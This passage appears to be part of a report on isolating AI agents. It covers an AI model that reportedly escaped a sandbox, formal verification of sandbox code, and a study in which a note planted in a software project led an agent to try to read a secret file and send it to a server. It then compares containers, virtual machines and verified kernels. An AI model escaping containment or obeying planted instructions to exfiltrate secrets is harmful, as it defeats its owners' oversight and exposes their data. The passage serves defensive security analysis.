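In April 2026, Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos model to try to escape from a sandbox, and the model succeeded. In response, Blain (2026) argued in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* that developers should formally verify a sandbox's code before putting a model inside it. Blain's tool, COBALT, looks for arithmetic faults in C and C++ programs using Z3, which determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once.

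One of Blain's examples is a program that reserves memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each and stores the total as a 32-bit number. Such a number can't exceed 2³² − 1. If *n* = 2²⁸, the total is 16 × 2²⁸ = 2³², which the computer records as zero, so the program reserves far too little memory. COBALT asks Z3 whether any *n* causes this, and Z3 answers with an example. If the programmer adds the limit *n* ≤ 2²⁸ − 1, the largest possible total is

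16 × (2²⁸ − 1) = 2³² − 16,

which fits. Z3 then proves that no permitted *n* causes the fault. Unlike a test, this covers every value in the range.

Blain ran COBALT on two NASA frameworks for flight software, the wolfSSL cryptography library and the Mosquitto messaging server, and reports faults in all four. The wolfSSL developers confirmed and fixed the fault in their library, though nobody has confirmed that it affected security. The Mosquitto team acknowledged the report. Blain says every team acknowledged the findings, but the paper's own list marks the NASA ones only as disclosed.

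None of the four programs is an AI sandbox. Blain had no access to the code that Mythos escaped from, and Anthropic has not said what kind of flaw the model used. The argument that COBALT would have caught the flaw therefore depends on the assumption that the flaw was arithmetic. COBALT also checks small fragments of a program in isolation, so it may report a fault that a check elsewhere in the program makes impossible. Blain did not measure how often this happens. A clean result shows that one calculation can't overflow, whereas seL4's functional correctness proof covers everything the kernel's C code does.

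#### A blocked action that stayed possible

Even a container without faults may leave open a route that its owner thinks is closed. *Beyond Guardrails*, a 2026 Brazilian study by Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa, tested an agent in three configurations of the same software. The first was permissive. The second removed some of the agent's tools, including those for starting programs and using the web. The third protected the resources themselves by making a secret file readable only by the administrator and cutting off the network paths to a test server.

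The researchers planted a note in a software project, telling the agent to read the secret file and send its contents to the server. They also tried the same actions in each configuration without going through the agent.

| Configuration | Direct attempts that read the file | Agent runs that obtained the secret | Agent runs that finished the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
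| Tools removed | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Resources protected | 0 of 3 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Removing tools did not change how often the agent obtained the secret. In the same configuration, direct attempts to start programs and contact the server also succeeded every time, although the agent no longer had tools for either. Protecting the file kept the secret from the agent, even though it tried to read the file in 8 of 10 runs.

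The experiment used one small model and one set of software. Because each result comes from only ten runs, the true rate behind "6 of 10" could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and the rate behind "0 of 10" could be as high as 28%. None of the 30 runs sent the exact secret to the server. When an agent with fewer tools tried and failed to use the network, Silva and colleagues could not tell what had stopped it.

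The direct attempts matter most to the plant's owner because they show how to test effect exclusivity, the assumption that an agent can affect the world only through its modelled interface. An engineer who deletes the "set valve" tool should also log in with the agent's account and try to reach the controller by other means.

### How much code the owner has to trust

A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel. The trusted computing base of an ordinary Linux container therefore includes the Linux kernel, whose source code has tens of millions of lines. That is more than a thousand times the size of seL4, which has about 10,000 verified lines.

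That ratio exaggerates the practical difference, because much of Linux is drivers for hardware that a particular computer doesn't have. But even 1% of Linux would be hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than anyone has verified in an operating system kernel of this kind. gVisor reduces the exposure by handling many of a program's requests itself, so fewer reach Linux, but the owner then has to trust gVisor's code as well.

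A virtual machine isolates a program further by giving it its own kernel. If an agent takes over that kernel, the software that runs the virtual machine can still contain the agent. Two of the six isolation mechanisms that Anthropic lists for Cowork would still work after such a takeover.

The count for seL4 is also incomplete, because a working system needs boot code, drivers and programs that share devices. The owner has to trust any of these that could give the AI model a route to the controller, but most of them run outside the kernel, where the proofs limit the damage they can do. The owner can even run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4 without having to trust Linux.

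### The case for ordinary sandboxes

Developers have good reasons to use unverified sandboxes anyway. A container takes almost no work to set up, whereas verifying seL4 took years, and the proofs cover only particular processors and settings. Cowork has to run on its customers' Macs and Windows computers, and few of them would replace their operating system to use it. The seL4 proofs also don't cover the many processor cores and graphics processors that a large language model needs. Babcock and colleagues had already pointed out that drivers for graphics processors are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware.

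Isolation can also slow people down. A sandbox built into the operating system adds little delay, while a virtual machine has to start up first. After the July incident, OpenAI said its strict new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". People may switch off security that slows them down too much, and Babcock and colleagues made usability one of their criteria for success because of this risk.

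Skilled attackers have also probed popular sandboxes for years, and the failures that Anthropic describes were not in those sandboxes. An owner with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by examining the custom software around a standard container than by replacing the container with a verified kernel.

Developers can combine several imperfect defences. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends fixed limits on what an agent can reach, together with classifiers that try to recognise attacks. It argues that fixed limits alone may make agents too restricted to be useful.

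Layers help a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers lets an attempt through with probability 0.01. The chance that one attempt gets through all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. But AI agents can make a great many attempts. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem. If that many agents each made 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

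1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Isolation is more likely to hold if monitoring stops the agents after their first few attempts. Shared components make it less likely to hold, because one flaw can then defeat several layers at once. If a proof's assumptions hold, repeated attempts don't weaken its guarantee.

The plant's owner can use both kinds of isolation, because the AI model and the controller have different needs. The model is large and needs ordinary hardware and software, so it can run in a standard container on its own computer. The controller is a small program that rarely changes, so it can run on a verified kernel or behind a data diode. If the model escapes from its container, it gains control of its own computer and perhaps others on the same network, but it cannot send the controller a command unless someone has left another connection between them.
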